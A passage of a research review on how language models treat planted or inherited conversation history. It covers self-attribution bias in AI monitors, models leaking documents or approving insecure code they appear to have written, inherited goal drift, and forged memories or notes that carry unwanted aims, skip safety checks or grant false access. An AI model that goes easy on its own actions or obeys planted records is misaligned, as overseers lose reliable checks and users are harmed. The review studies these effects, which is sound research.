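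With nothing added, the count was correct at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs, and again when Serval repeated the runs on a second machine. He then placed a list of the codes already seen before every new entry, which should have helped the model spot duplicates. As a control, he used a longer block of irrelevant prose and invented codes. The count went wrong in all 20 runs with each block. The error rate for the sums and codes hardly changed, at 0.77% with nothing added, 0.57% with the list and 0.58% with the irrelevant block. The data are still consistent with a moderate increase.

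The list was shorter than the irrelevant block, but the first counting error came at a median of step 18 with the list and step 114 with the block, so length alone does not explain the damage to the count. Serval suspected that relevant material was more disruptive. He then tried irrelevant codes in the same format as the list, and the count failed within 200 steps in 19 of 20 runs with the codes and 19 of 20 with the list. The statistical comparison was inconclusive, so format may matter more than relevance, but he has not established this.

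These blocks were in the incoming message, not the assistant's turns, so clutter can disrupt a value that a model carries from one reply to the next even when nobody has planted a mistake. Some late errors also occur without any earlier ones. Serval counted failures to handle duplicates correctly, using only steps where the model had made no earlier mistake of any kind. One machine had three failures in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and five in 385 after it. Eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that self-conditioning does not explain all of the decline in long tasks.

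Clutter in the history can't easily explain the effect of planted mistakes. Sinha and colleagues kept the history's length and format the same, and accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Clutter also wouldn't lead a model to choose the planted option so much more often than the other wrong ones.

### Copying and its limits

The results on repeated questions fit copying well, because the models mostly repeated the planted answer even though the researchers had picked it at random. Nam and colleagues saw the same tendency with correct answers to programming problems. They wrote a working solution to each of five problems, using a different approach from the usual one. On three of the problems, Sonnet 4.6 never used this approach beforehand, but used it in all 50 attempts after seeing the solution five times as its own earlier reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its approach on any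 of the five, so the tendency differs between models.

Copying explains the running-total result less well, because repeating an earlier number seldom gives a sensible next one. It also fails to predict what happens when researchers correct an agent's record. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, relying on the transcript as its record of what it has already done. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through planning tasks, after the agents had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. The researchers edited the record, restored the environment exactly as it was, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points. The table shows what share of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries were right at the end.

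| Change to the record | Entries correct at the end |
| --- | --- |
| None, apart from filler to match length | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

In the last case, the plan still contained the wrong value, but the rewritten record showed the correct one. Accuracy was 6.4 points lower with the rewritten record than with the unedited one. This drop is hard to explain if the models copied whatever value they saw, because seeing the correct value should then have helped. It is also hard to explain if seeing a mistake causes further mistakes, since the researchers had removed the mistake from view.

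One likely reason is that the rewritten record marks the entry as finished, so the model has no cause to return to it. But that entry accounts for only 2.3 points of the loss. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the other 4.1 points, which come from entries not mentioned in the edit. The comparison between the note and the rewritten action is also imperfect, because the note appeared as a user message and indicated that work remained, while the rewritten action appeared as the agent's own. About 71% of the runs also used up their allotted steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

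### Relying on a false record

A model that acts on false information may be reasoning well from what it has been told. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this more directly in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database, then separately varied whether the record showed that the change had succeeded or failed and whether the database actually contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 continued from each combination in 65 tasks and completed the following shares.

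| What the record reported | Change absent from database | Change present in database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did best when the record was true. A report of success reduced the completion rate by 17 points if the change was missing and raised it by 10 if the change was there. In six of the eight models the researchers eventually tested, the effect of a success report was clearly more positive when the change was there than when it was missing. Some of the resulting mistakes were sensible given the record. In tasks where the original change had added a database row, Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

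The model could have checked the database first, so its reliance on the record was only partly reasonable. The two reports also differed in more than their truth, because only the failure message specified that no data had changed. The experiment shows that models rely on the record of a task, but it doesn't show that they give extra weight to their own words, because these reports came from a tool.

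In one experiment, Serval did alter the model's own words, replacing the count in one of Qwen3-8B's replies partway through the ledger with a number that was 10 too high. When he checked 16 to 20 steps later, the model's count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. When he instead placed a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to it, after a median of one step. Without the reminders, each later step was still correct given the number before it. The ledger's rules required a running count, so adding one to the last number was a reasonable way to continue.

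Turn accuracy in the running-total task is meant to exclude errors inherited from a wrong earlier total. If Sinha and colleagues scored the planted histories by their stated definition, a model that added correctly to a wrong total would get full marks, so reliance on that total can't explain the drop. Their result for reasoning models raises some doubt about whether they scored this way. If those models ignored their earlier answers and added up all the numbers again, they would reach the true total, but the change from the wrong previous total would be incorrect and their scores should have fallen. Either the models used the previous total without mentioning it, or the scoring also accepted the true total. If ordinary models got credit only for the true total, some of their apparent self-conditioning would be reliance on a false premise.

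That explanation does not apply to the repeated questions in *Pigeonholing*, because each question contained all the information needed to answer it without building on the earlier answer.

### Expecting an unreliable speaker to stay unreliable

A text predictor may also infer from a run of mistakes that the speaker is error-prone, even if it doesn't identify itself as the speaker. Suppose it starts with a 99% probability that the speaker is careful, with an error rate of 1%, and a 1% probability that the speaker is careless, with an error rate of 50%. It then processes ten answers, three of them wrong. A careless speaker is about 1,050 times as likely as a careful one to produce that record. The predictor should now assign a probability of about 91% to the speaker being careless, and about 46% to the next answer being wrong.

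Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the models drift toward a personality that makes errors. This would explain why accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose. It would also explain why greater size didn't help, since larger models are generally better at predicting how a text will continue. It could also explain why reasoning models escaped the effect, if their training had moved them away from predicting likely text and toward getting the answer right.

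The same inference doesn't explain the results for repeated questions well. If the model were predicting a generally unreliable assistant, it should have given a wider range of wrong answers. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, the wrong answers clustered around the planted one, and correct planted answers narrowed the range just as much. The agent results don't support this explanation either, because hiding the mistake should have made the agent look more reliable and improved its later work.

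If the scoring worked as described, the most plausible of these explanations for the running total is still that the model predicts further mistakes. A useful next test would put the same wrong totals under another speaker's name and ask the assistant to take over. Comparing the two drops in accuracy would show whether it matters that the mistakes appear to be the model's own.

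## Judging the same content under a different apparent author

AI models increasingly check their own work. A coding agent may change a program and then judge whether the change is safe to use, and an email assistant may forward a document and then rate how risky that was. These checks allow a cleaner test of the effect of apparent authorship than jailbreaks or running totals, because researchers can keep the content the same and change only its apparent author.

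*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this way. The models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when the transcript implied that they had taken it, a tendency the researchers call *self-attribution bias*. The bias was strongest for work the model had produced itself, and it often disappeared when the researchers put another model's work in the assistant's place.

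### Apparent author and real author

Khullar and colleagues varied the apparent author by changing where the work appeared in the transcript. In the baseline, the work is in a user message in a new conversation, usually with no statement of who produced it. In the *previous-turn* format, the work is an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks the model to rate it. In the *same-turn* format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

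They varied the real author separately from the apparent one. In on-policy tests the model rated its own output, and in off-policy tests it rated output from another model or a person. An off-policy test in the previous-turn format therefore consists of a fabricated assistant turn followed by a request to rate it.

Even the on-policy previous-turn tests involve some copying, since the software saves the model's work and inserts it into the transcript for rating. The model has no memory of producing the work, so real authorship can affect the rating only through the text, for instance because a model's own patches are more predictable to it than another model's.

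Most of the main experiments used SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in software projects. Each fault comes with automatic tests that check whether a code change, or *patch*, fixes it. Khullar and colleagues chose faults that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be plausible. For their security experiments, they hid comments in the code to encourage insecure programming, and kept only the patches in which the model had followed them. The models then rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it.

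### Measuring the shift in ratings

For each piece of work i, the rating shift is the self-attributed rating minus the baseline rating:

Δᵢ = r_self(i) − r_base(i)

A positive shift in correctness ratings means the model is more lenient, as does a negative shift in risk ratings. Suppose a model scores each of four patches out of 10 for correctness, and two of the patches work.

| Patch | Works? | Baseline rating | Self-attributed rating | Shift |
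| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B | Yes | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| C | No | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| D | No | 3 | 5 | +2 |

The average shift is 1.5 points, but the broken patches gain 2.5 on average and the working ones 0.5. This difference matters more to a developer than the average, because if every rating rose by the same amount, the developer could require a higher score before accepting a patch.

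AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the ratings separate good work from bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1 and a random one 0.5. In the example, both working patches are rated higher than both broken ones in the baseline, so AUROC is 1. With self-attribution, B ties with C, so AUROC falls to 3.5/4, or 0.875.

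In the real correctness test, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the model rated its patch in the reply that contained it. The model therefore scored a broken patch above a working one in about 1 comparison in 100 in the baseline, but in about 1 in 9 in the same-turn format. As in the example, scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In one of the security settings, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the hidden comments.

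Khullar and colleagues varied how much reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the security test and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases, longer reasoning weakened it. They suggest this may be because their software removes the reasoning and leaves only the finished work, which makes the interaction more off-policy.

### When another model did the work

For most pairs of models, a patch from another model did not get the same lenient treatment when placed in the assistant's position, which suggests that position alone is not enough to cause the bias. In the correctness test, AUROC stayed at 0.99 for off-policy patches in both self-attributed formats. When models rated their own and one another's patches, the shifts were generally largest where the same model had written and rated the patch.

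This comparison also makes it unlikely that the bias comes from the wording of the prompts. If the baseline prompt encouraged harsher ratings in general, the gap between the formats should have been about the same for another model's work.

It is unclear which model did the ratings in this comparison and what it was told. According to the paper's text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the rater behind the AUROC figures, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the difference could come from Sonnet 4 being a better judge of that code. An appendix says that the rater "is told" when a different model produced the work, which would weaken the test if it applied to the previous-turn format, but the published prompts for the correctness test include no such statement. The pattern across many pairs of models is better evidence than the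 AUROC figures alone, although the question about the prompts affects it too.

Planted text sometimes made models judge more harshly. In one off-policy test, models rated how harmful essays about ethical dilemmas were, with and without the suggestion that the essays were their own. Seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the essays seemed to be their own, including Gemma 3 27B, which was harsher by 2.42 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.54. These figures fit poorly with the researchers' summary of the essay tests, which describes lenient shifts as more common.

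Models that monitor their own behavior are usually tested on whether they can tell good actions from bad ones in a fixed set, often drawn from other models. A monitor could score 0.99 on that test and do noticeably worse on its own live output. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new context before asking for a rating. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) similarly proposes using a separate session to review other kinds of model output.

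### Computer use, where planted actions did shift ratings

The main exception comes from 200 written scenarios in which a model operates a computer. Half involve phishing or scam emails, and the rest include fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications. The researchers supplied all the actions, but the models still rated many of them as less risky when the models appeared to have taken them. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes the same bias. Models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after being forced to click it than when they judged the action in isolation.

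In one computer-use test, an on-policy simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals from low to high risk.

One possible reason for the exception is that the models judged a hypothetical action in the baseline but a completed one in the self-attributed formats. A cautious assistant might rate a suspicious link as very risky to click because a high rating could still prevent the click. After the click, the rating can no longer prevent anything, and the model may also take the absence of visible harm as a sign that the link was safe. Both effects could lower the risk rating no matter who had clicked.

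The difference between a proposal and a completed act explains the code results less well. A patch in an earlier assistant message is finished work whichever model wrote it, yet models were usually no more lenient toward another model's patch in that position. The difference could still explain much of the computer-use result, but to test this, researchers would need a condition in which someone else had already clicked the link.

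Style may also matter, because a long patch contains many choices of naming and structure that could reveal a different author, while a click on a link looks much the same whoever makes it. Planted clicks may therefore pass as the model's own more easily than planted patches. Khullar and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers also excluded trials in which the model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The measured shift in ratings therefore applies only to trials in which the model went along with the planted history. If the models that disavowed an action would also have rated it harshly, the average shift over all trials would be smaller.

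### Telling the model who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues call a cue *explicit* if the prompt states who produced the work, and *implicit* if only the work's position in the transcript suggests it. To test explicit cues, they kept insecure patches in the user's message and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't say who had. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on the 10-point scale. Moving a model's own patch into an assistant turn had a much larger effect.

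Telling a model "you wrote this" conflicts with the transcript if the patch is in a user's message. When Li and colleagues asked models who had written a piece of text, Qwen3.8-27B almost never claimed to have written text under the user's marker. Explicit cues may therefore have had a small effect because the models did not accept them, in which case the test provides little evidence about how models treat work they accept as their own.

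Labels can still produce a consistent effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements at a time from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote nothing themselves, a judge could not recognize its own selection by its wording. The researchers then labeled each selection as the judge's own or as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

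| Who really made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by a little over 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. The "own" label raised ratings and the "other" label lowered them, compared with the scores the judges gave without labels.

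The effects may be similar in size to those for insecure patches, even though the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. A change of 0.42 points is 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a 10-point scale. Explicit labels may have a small effect that a large experiment can easily detect but that is easy to overlook beside the shifts from implicit cues. The tasks also differ, since story selections have no right answer, while a security flaw is often obvious.

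Labels had a much larger effect when the model had to take a position on a moral dilemma. Wang and Koch presented models with a view the models did not hold and told them it was their own previous answer, the user's, or another AI's. GPT-4o came to prefer that view in 91% of trials when it was labeled as its own, 44% when it was labeled as the user's, and 17% when it was labeled as another AI's. Most of the newer models were far less affected. The gap between the "own" and "another AI" labels was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, although it was 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. The effect depended mainly on the word "your", and models adopted the view much less often when it was removed.

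### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct a mistake without being asked to rate it. In one condition, the mistake was in the assistant's reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the same mistake, and the model started a new reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model ended its turn without comment when this answer was in its own reply, but explained that the sum is 2 when the answer was in the user's message.

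If A_model is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after a mistake in its own reply, and A_user is the share after a mistake in the user's message, the *self-correction blind spot* is

B = 1 − A_model / A_user

A value of 0 means the model recovers equally often wherever the mistake appears, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from mistakes in its own reply but sometimes recovers from those in the user's message. On one set of simple questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered from 46.2% of mistakes in its own reply and 90.6% of those in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.462/0.906, or 0.49.

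Tsui tested 14 openly available non-reasoning models on simple questions and multi-step mathematics, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots, so reasoning helped more here than it did with self-attribution bias.

All these mistakes were planted, yet their position had a large effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for planted patches, because the tasks differ. Khullar and colleagues asked models for a rating after a complete turn, while Tsui's models had to interrupt a reply already under way. In the 1 + 1 example, the reply already looks finished, and a model that only continues text would probably end it there.

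Other results in the study support this reading. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no change to the model or the apparent author. Tsui also counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets used to train chat models. The median example contained none of these words in five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large reasoning datasets. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Qi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for jailbreaks that use planted openings, saying that the training data rarely included replies that start badly and then recover.

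Tsui also found that authorship and position changed together. After a mistake in the assistant's reply, the model is still in the middle of that turn, whereas after a mistake in the user's message it starts a new one. Tsui therefore claims only that a model's role in the conversation affects correction, not that authorship does. Mistakes from the user are also not always easier to reject. In *Pigeonholing*, they often misled models at least as much as mistakes from the assistant did.

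For a more natural test, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them into a user's message. The models corrected 4.3–10.8% of them, which shows only that models fail to correct at least some genuine mistakes they are able to recognize. It doesn't show that the blind spot is smaller for genuine mistakes, because A_model was zero by construction (every mistake in the collection had gone uncorrected) and the model may not have known the right answer to many of the questions.

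### Does commitment explain the bias?

Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias with people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. They either left its first answer visible in the transcript or replaced it with "xx".

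Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. The researchers then repeated the experiment and told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. Gemma now changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. In this case, an explicit statement about where the answer came from removed the bias toward keeping it, which is difficult to explain if Gemma was merely anchored on any answer it could see.

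In another experiment, the model was asked which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model was not simply copying. But the planted answers were always wrong and the model's own were always right, so this experiment does not show that the model kept its answers because they were its own.

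A planted answer can also influence judgments on other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a Yes or No as the assistant's reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked another question about chess. The experiment covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open-weight models. Armstrong measured the effect as

κ = ℓ(second answer | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first answer No)

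where ℓ is the logarithm of the odds of answering Yes to the second question. If the model says Yes with probability 0.6 after a planted Yes and 0.5 after a planted No, κ is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.41. A positive κ means that the first answer pulls the second in the same direction.

Armstrong calls this influence *self-commitment*. It doesn't require the model to have chosen the first answer, and it doesn't depend on training as an assistant, since it also occurred in the study's three base models. However, both the Yes and the No appeared in the assistant's turn, so the comparison can't show whether the same answer from another speaker would have had less influence. Ordinary consistency within a text could explain the influence.

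Wang and Koch came closer to testing whether a model defends a position because it appears to be its own. After a model had adopted a planted view, they gave it an argument for the view it had originally preferred. GPT-4o kept the planted view in about 24% of these trials, whether the prompt attributed that view to GPT-4o, the user or another AI. This is evidence against the idea that apparent authorship made GPT-4o defend the view, although the trials are not fully comparable. The apparent author affected whether GPT-4o adopted the view in the first place. It rarely adopted views attributed to another AI, and those it did adopt may have been unusually convincing to it.

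### Familiar text in the assistant's turn

A simpler explanation is that models favor text that is predictable to them. Researchers measure predictability with *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words it is processing. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, and Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave low-perplexity text higher scores. This preference would explain why the bias was strongest for on-policy work.

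Familiarity alone predicts that a model should also favor its own work in the baseline, where the words are just as familiar. One of the researchers answered a question about this on *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, a LessWrong post about the study, saying that models in the baseline were hardly more lenient toward their own code than toward other models' code. Differences in code quality could hide some favoritism, but a strong general preference for familiar text would probably have been visible. Chae and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in unlabeled ratings after excluding two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores and adjusting for the quality of the selections. Their result is weaker evidence about familiarity, because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences.

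For code, the large shift in ratings occurs when the model's own patch is in an assistant turn. Its own patch gets little extra credit in a user's message, and another model's patch usually gets little in an assistant turn, so neither position nor familiarity is enough to explain the results. The most plausible explanation is that the model treats work as its own when the role marker and the text both indicate that it wrote it, and then rates it more leniently. This is a form of commitment that depends on recognizing the text. The explanation also fits the weak effect of saying "you wrote this" about a patch in a user's message.

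The evidence for recognition is still indirect, because Khullar and colleagues did not ask the models who wrote each patch and compare the answers with the ratings. A favorable judgment may also make a model more likely to accept authorship, since Wang and colleagues found that some models claimed successful coding work as their own more often than failed work. Researchers could separate these possibilities by rewording a model's own patch without changing what the code does. If the reworded patch no longer received a higher rating in the assistant's turn, the bias would have to depend on the wording rather than the quality of the work.

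## Histories and notes inherited from another model

A model often has to work from text that another model wrote. A service may switch models partway through a conversation, and an agent may begin a new session with notes from an earlier one. The new model could adopt the earlier model's style, its aims or the permissions recorded in the text.

A model can imitate the earlier text in a history without defending that text as its own or claiming to have written it. Researchers have mostly measured imitation rather than acceptance of authorship.

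### The style of earlier replies

Tian measured imitation in conversations that one model starts and another takes over after the fourth turn. To score identity, Tian trained a classifier to tell 11 models apart by their replies in conversations that each had handled alone. For a new reply, the classifier estimates the probability P that the first model wrote it. The score is the logarithm of the odds, or *logit*:

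s = ln [ P / (1 − P) ]

Because the user's messages were scripted in advance, Tian could compare a model's fifth reply to the same messages after four turns by another model and after four turns of its own. Across ten pairs of models, the inherited history raised the score by an average of 6.52 logits. That multiplies the odds that the other model wrote the reply by about 680, enough to raise a probability of 0.1% to 40%.

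Tian then altered the four inherited replies and kept the user's fifth message the same.

| Change to the inherited replies | Effect on the new model's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Formatting removed | Shift falls by 63% if the new model is a cheaper one from the same company, and by 23% for open models |
| Restated by another model | Shift falls by 2.73 or 4.33 logits, depending on which model did the restating |
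| Restated in the new model's own style | Shift falls by 3.61 logits for open models |
| Rewritten in a third model's style | Reply moves 1.96 logits toward the third model |

Most of the effect comes from style. The new model imitated the first model much less when the earlier replies were restated in the new model's own phrasing, even though the content was roughly the same. This result leaves some doubt, because a paraphrase can lose content and a model might respond differently to phrasing that is its own. Rewriting the history in a third model's style avoids the second problem. The new model's reply still moved toward the third model, by 1.14 logits when Tian also excluded suspiciously short paraphrases. An attempt to have outside models edit replies into a chosen style failed because the edits drifted toward the editors' own styles.

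Formatting usually matters less than wording. It accounts for most of the shift only when both models come from the same company, perhaps because their wording is already similar. The new model isn't copying whole phrases, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the history, and masking them left the shift unchanged.

The imitation persisted after the switch. Six turns later, the score was still 6.24 logits higher than in the new model's own conversations, and it was 1.48 higher when the user moved on to an unrelated task. Closed models shifted less than open ones. When they took over conversations from open models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved 3.98 logits toward the open models and GPT-6.1 Sol moved 0.21, while open models moved by 6.8 to 12.9.

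### Sounding like another model

In these results, a classifier infers the model's identity from the text. Tian also asked models which model they were and found the answers useless as evidence. DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, even though these had no inherited history. A suitable system prompt made every substitute claim to be the model it had replaced.

The substitutes adopted the first model's style but not some of its habits. When Tian asked them to flip a coin or choose random numbers, their answers distinguished them from the first model in every session, both before and after the switch. A long conversation can change such choices, but the first model's history did not make the substitutes choose as the first model would.

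Tian did not ask the models who had written the first four turns, so the study measures imitation of style but does not show whether the models accepted those turns as their own. A model could notice from the difference in style that someone else had written the text and still copy that style.

### Working habits and earlier answers

Imitation extends to how a model goes about a task. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models between sessions of shopping, travel planning and web search. They measured features such as the length of a search query and calculated how far each one moved:

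π = (v_inherited − v_own) / (v_source − v_own)

Here v_own is the new model's average with its own history, v_source is the earlier model's average, and v_inherited is the new model's average after the switch. If a model normally uses 4 words per query, its predecessor used 10, and the model uses 7 after taking over, π is 0.5.

Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions budgets and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's shopping history, it did so almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger model's history, and its results generally improved. When Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same pattern of successes and failures, a stronger model's history still helped and a weaker one's still hurt, so inherited mistakes can't be the whole explanation. Removing the earlier model's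 reasoning, or summarizing its sessions, reduced the imitation. None of these conditions changed who appeared to have written the history, so they don't show whether the new model took it for its own work.

A model may also keep to answers it has inherited. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another write the last. In one test, the user asked about a passage that stayed in context throughout. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.5 points lower after GPT-5-nano's answers than after its own. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the later model sometimes treats earlier answers as settled and doesn't return to the passage.

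That would come closer to acceptance than copying a style does. However, only 22% of the switches in this test had a statistically clear effect, and some of those effects were improvements. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher after every other model's answers than after its own. The quality of the inherited answers may matter more than which model wrote them.

### Inherited aims

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested whether a model adopts the aim its predecessor was pursuing. The system prompt told an agent to maximize profit from trading stocks, while later messages pressed it to reduce emissions. On their own, all the newer models kept pursuing profit for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o-mini drifted toward reducing emissions. When the newer models took over one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued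 the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

Menon and colleagues tested whether a model's own history influences it more than another model's by letting each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewriting the system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched at once, although it had continued GPT-4o-mini's drift in the earlier test. We would expect the opposite if a model's own history had more influence. However, the tests differ in too many ways to settle the question, since GPT-4o-mini's history shows an agent disobeying its instructions, while the model's own history shows an agent following instructions that later changed.

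A model can also continue a predecessor's course without adopting its aim. In a longer version of the experiment, most of the models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required using the whole budget, but it could equally be reluctance to undo existing work. Coding agents face a similar situation. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that they inherit another model's unfinished code along with its transcript.

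### Notes for a later session

An agent's notes can carry an aim further than a transcript can, because many systems load notes into every new session. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested this with pairs of sessions. In the first session, a system prompt gave the agent an aim its users would not want, but the agent could not act on it, for instance because it lacked a tool. In the second, the agent received a neutral system prompt, an unrelated task and the first agent's notes, and it was able to act on the aim. In the main tests, the same model was used for both sessions. A run counted only if the first agent wrote down the aim and the second carried it out.

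In one scenario, the first agent worked at a bank's fraud desk and believed it should freeze any account showing a certain pattern and report the holder. In the second session, the flagged customer's file showed that she had simply moved to Lisbon. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze her account in seven of eight runs. It never did so when the first agent had received a neutral prompt.

Across 20 scenarios, the second session's agent acted on the first agent's aim in 58% of runs when the first prompt stated the aim, and in 18% when the prompt described only the agent's values and left it to work out an aim. With the aim stated, rates ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers searched for an effective first prompt separately for each model. A low rate might reflect a poor prompt, a first agent that seldom wrote the aim down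 or a more careful second agent. Because of this search, the rates also show only that the aim can carry over, not how often it would in ordinary use.

Das and colleagues also ran the second session with and without a suitable opportunity. In runs without one, the agent lacked permission, a monitor was active or the occasion had not arisen. Agents attempted the action in 72% of runs with an opportunity and 32% of runs without one, though the latter rate ranged from 0% to 85% across scenarios. The agents were therefore partly sensitive to the situation. But an agent that had adopted the aim and was planning around it would presumably wait for an opportunity, so many of the attempts made without one look more like obedience to a standing instruction.

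Models sometimes acted on the aim more often when a different model had written the notes. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of eight runs with its own notes and in five of eight with notes from GPT-5 Mini. The difference probably comes from how readily the first model wrote a note, because in most such cases the second model almost always acted when the researchers planted one directly. Unlike models' leniency toward their own code, obeying a note doesn't seem to depend on recognizing the text. However, a short note may contain too few signs of its author for a model to notice a difference.

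Some sessions rejected the notes. In a test with up to 100 unrelated sessions in between, Gemini 3.1 Pro added a warning that its memory contained a hostile instruction, and the aim had no effect after that. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged another note to be inconsistent with its environment or injected. Rejecting the note was sensible, but an earlier session of the same model had written it, so a model can be mistaken about a note's origin even when it is right to distrust the note.

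Das and colleagues say that the second agent inherits the aim as "trusted prior state". They measured whether the agent acted, but did not ask it who had written the note or test the same note attributed to someone else, so a model that followed any instruction in its context could have produced the same rates.

### Remembered checks and permissions

Agents may act on forged records of work they never did. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave agents false records of their own past reasoning that implied a safety check was unnecessary. The agents acted on these records in up to 100% of trials, and in about half when they could also see competing evidence. Karamchandani and colleagues argue that agents accept such records as evidence of their own work, whereas a plain instruction to skip the check would stand out. They did not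 measure how often undefended agents would follow the plain instruction, so they have not tested this comparison directly. The models they used, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were also fairly old.

Access decisions test more directly whether the stated source matters. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five models a false memory that a user named Alice was an administrator, then had them decide on her access requests. The table shows the share of requests that the models wrongly granted.

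| How the memory described Alice's role | Two Claude models | Three other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated as fact | 81% | 81% |
| Stated as fact, attributed to a user | 47% and 81% | 79–81% |
| Stated as fact, attributed to an official record | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an administrator | 0% | 24–40% |

The mix of requests largely determined the 81% figure, so comparing the rows is more informative than noting that the figure repeats across models. Attributing the claim to a user substantially changed the results only for Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas expressing doubt reduced wrong decisions in every model. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) similarly reports that an official-sounding source had little effect on whether models relied on an outdated note. Removing the label that marked the text as notes did increase their reliance on it, so models do respond to some signs of where information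 came from.

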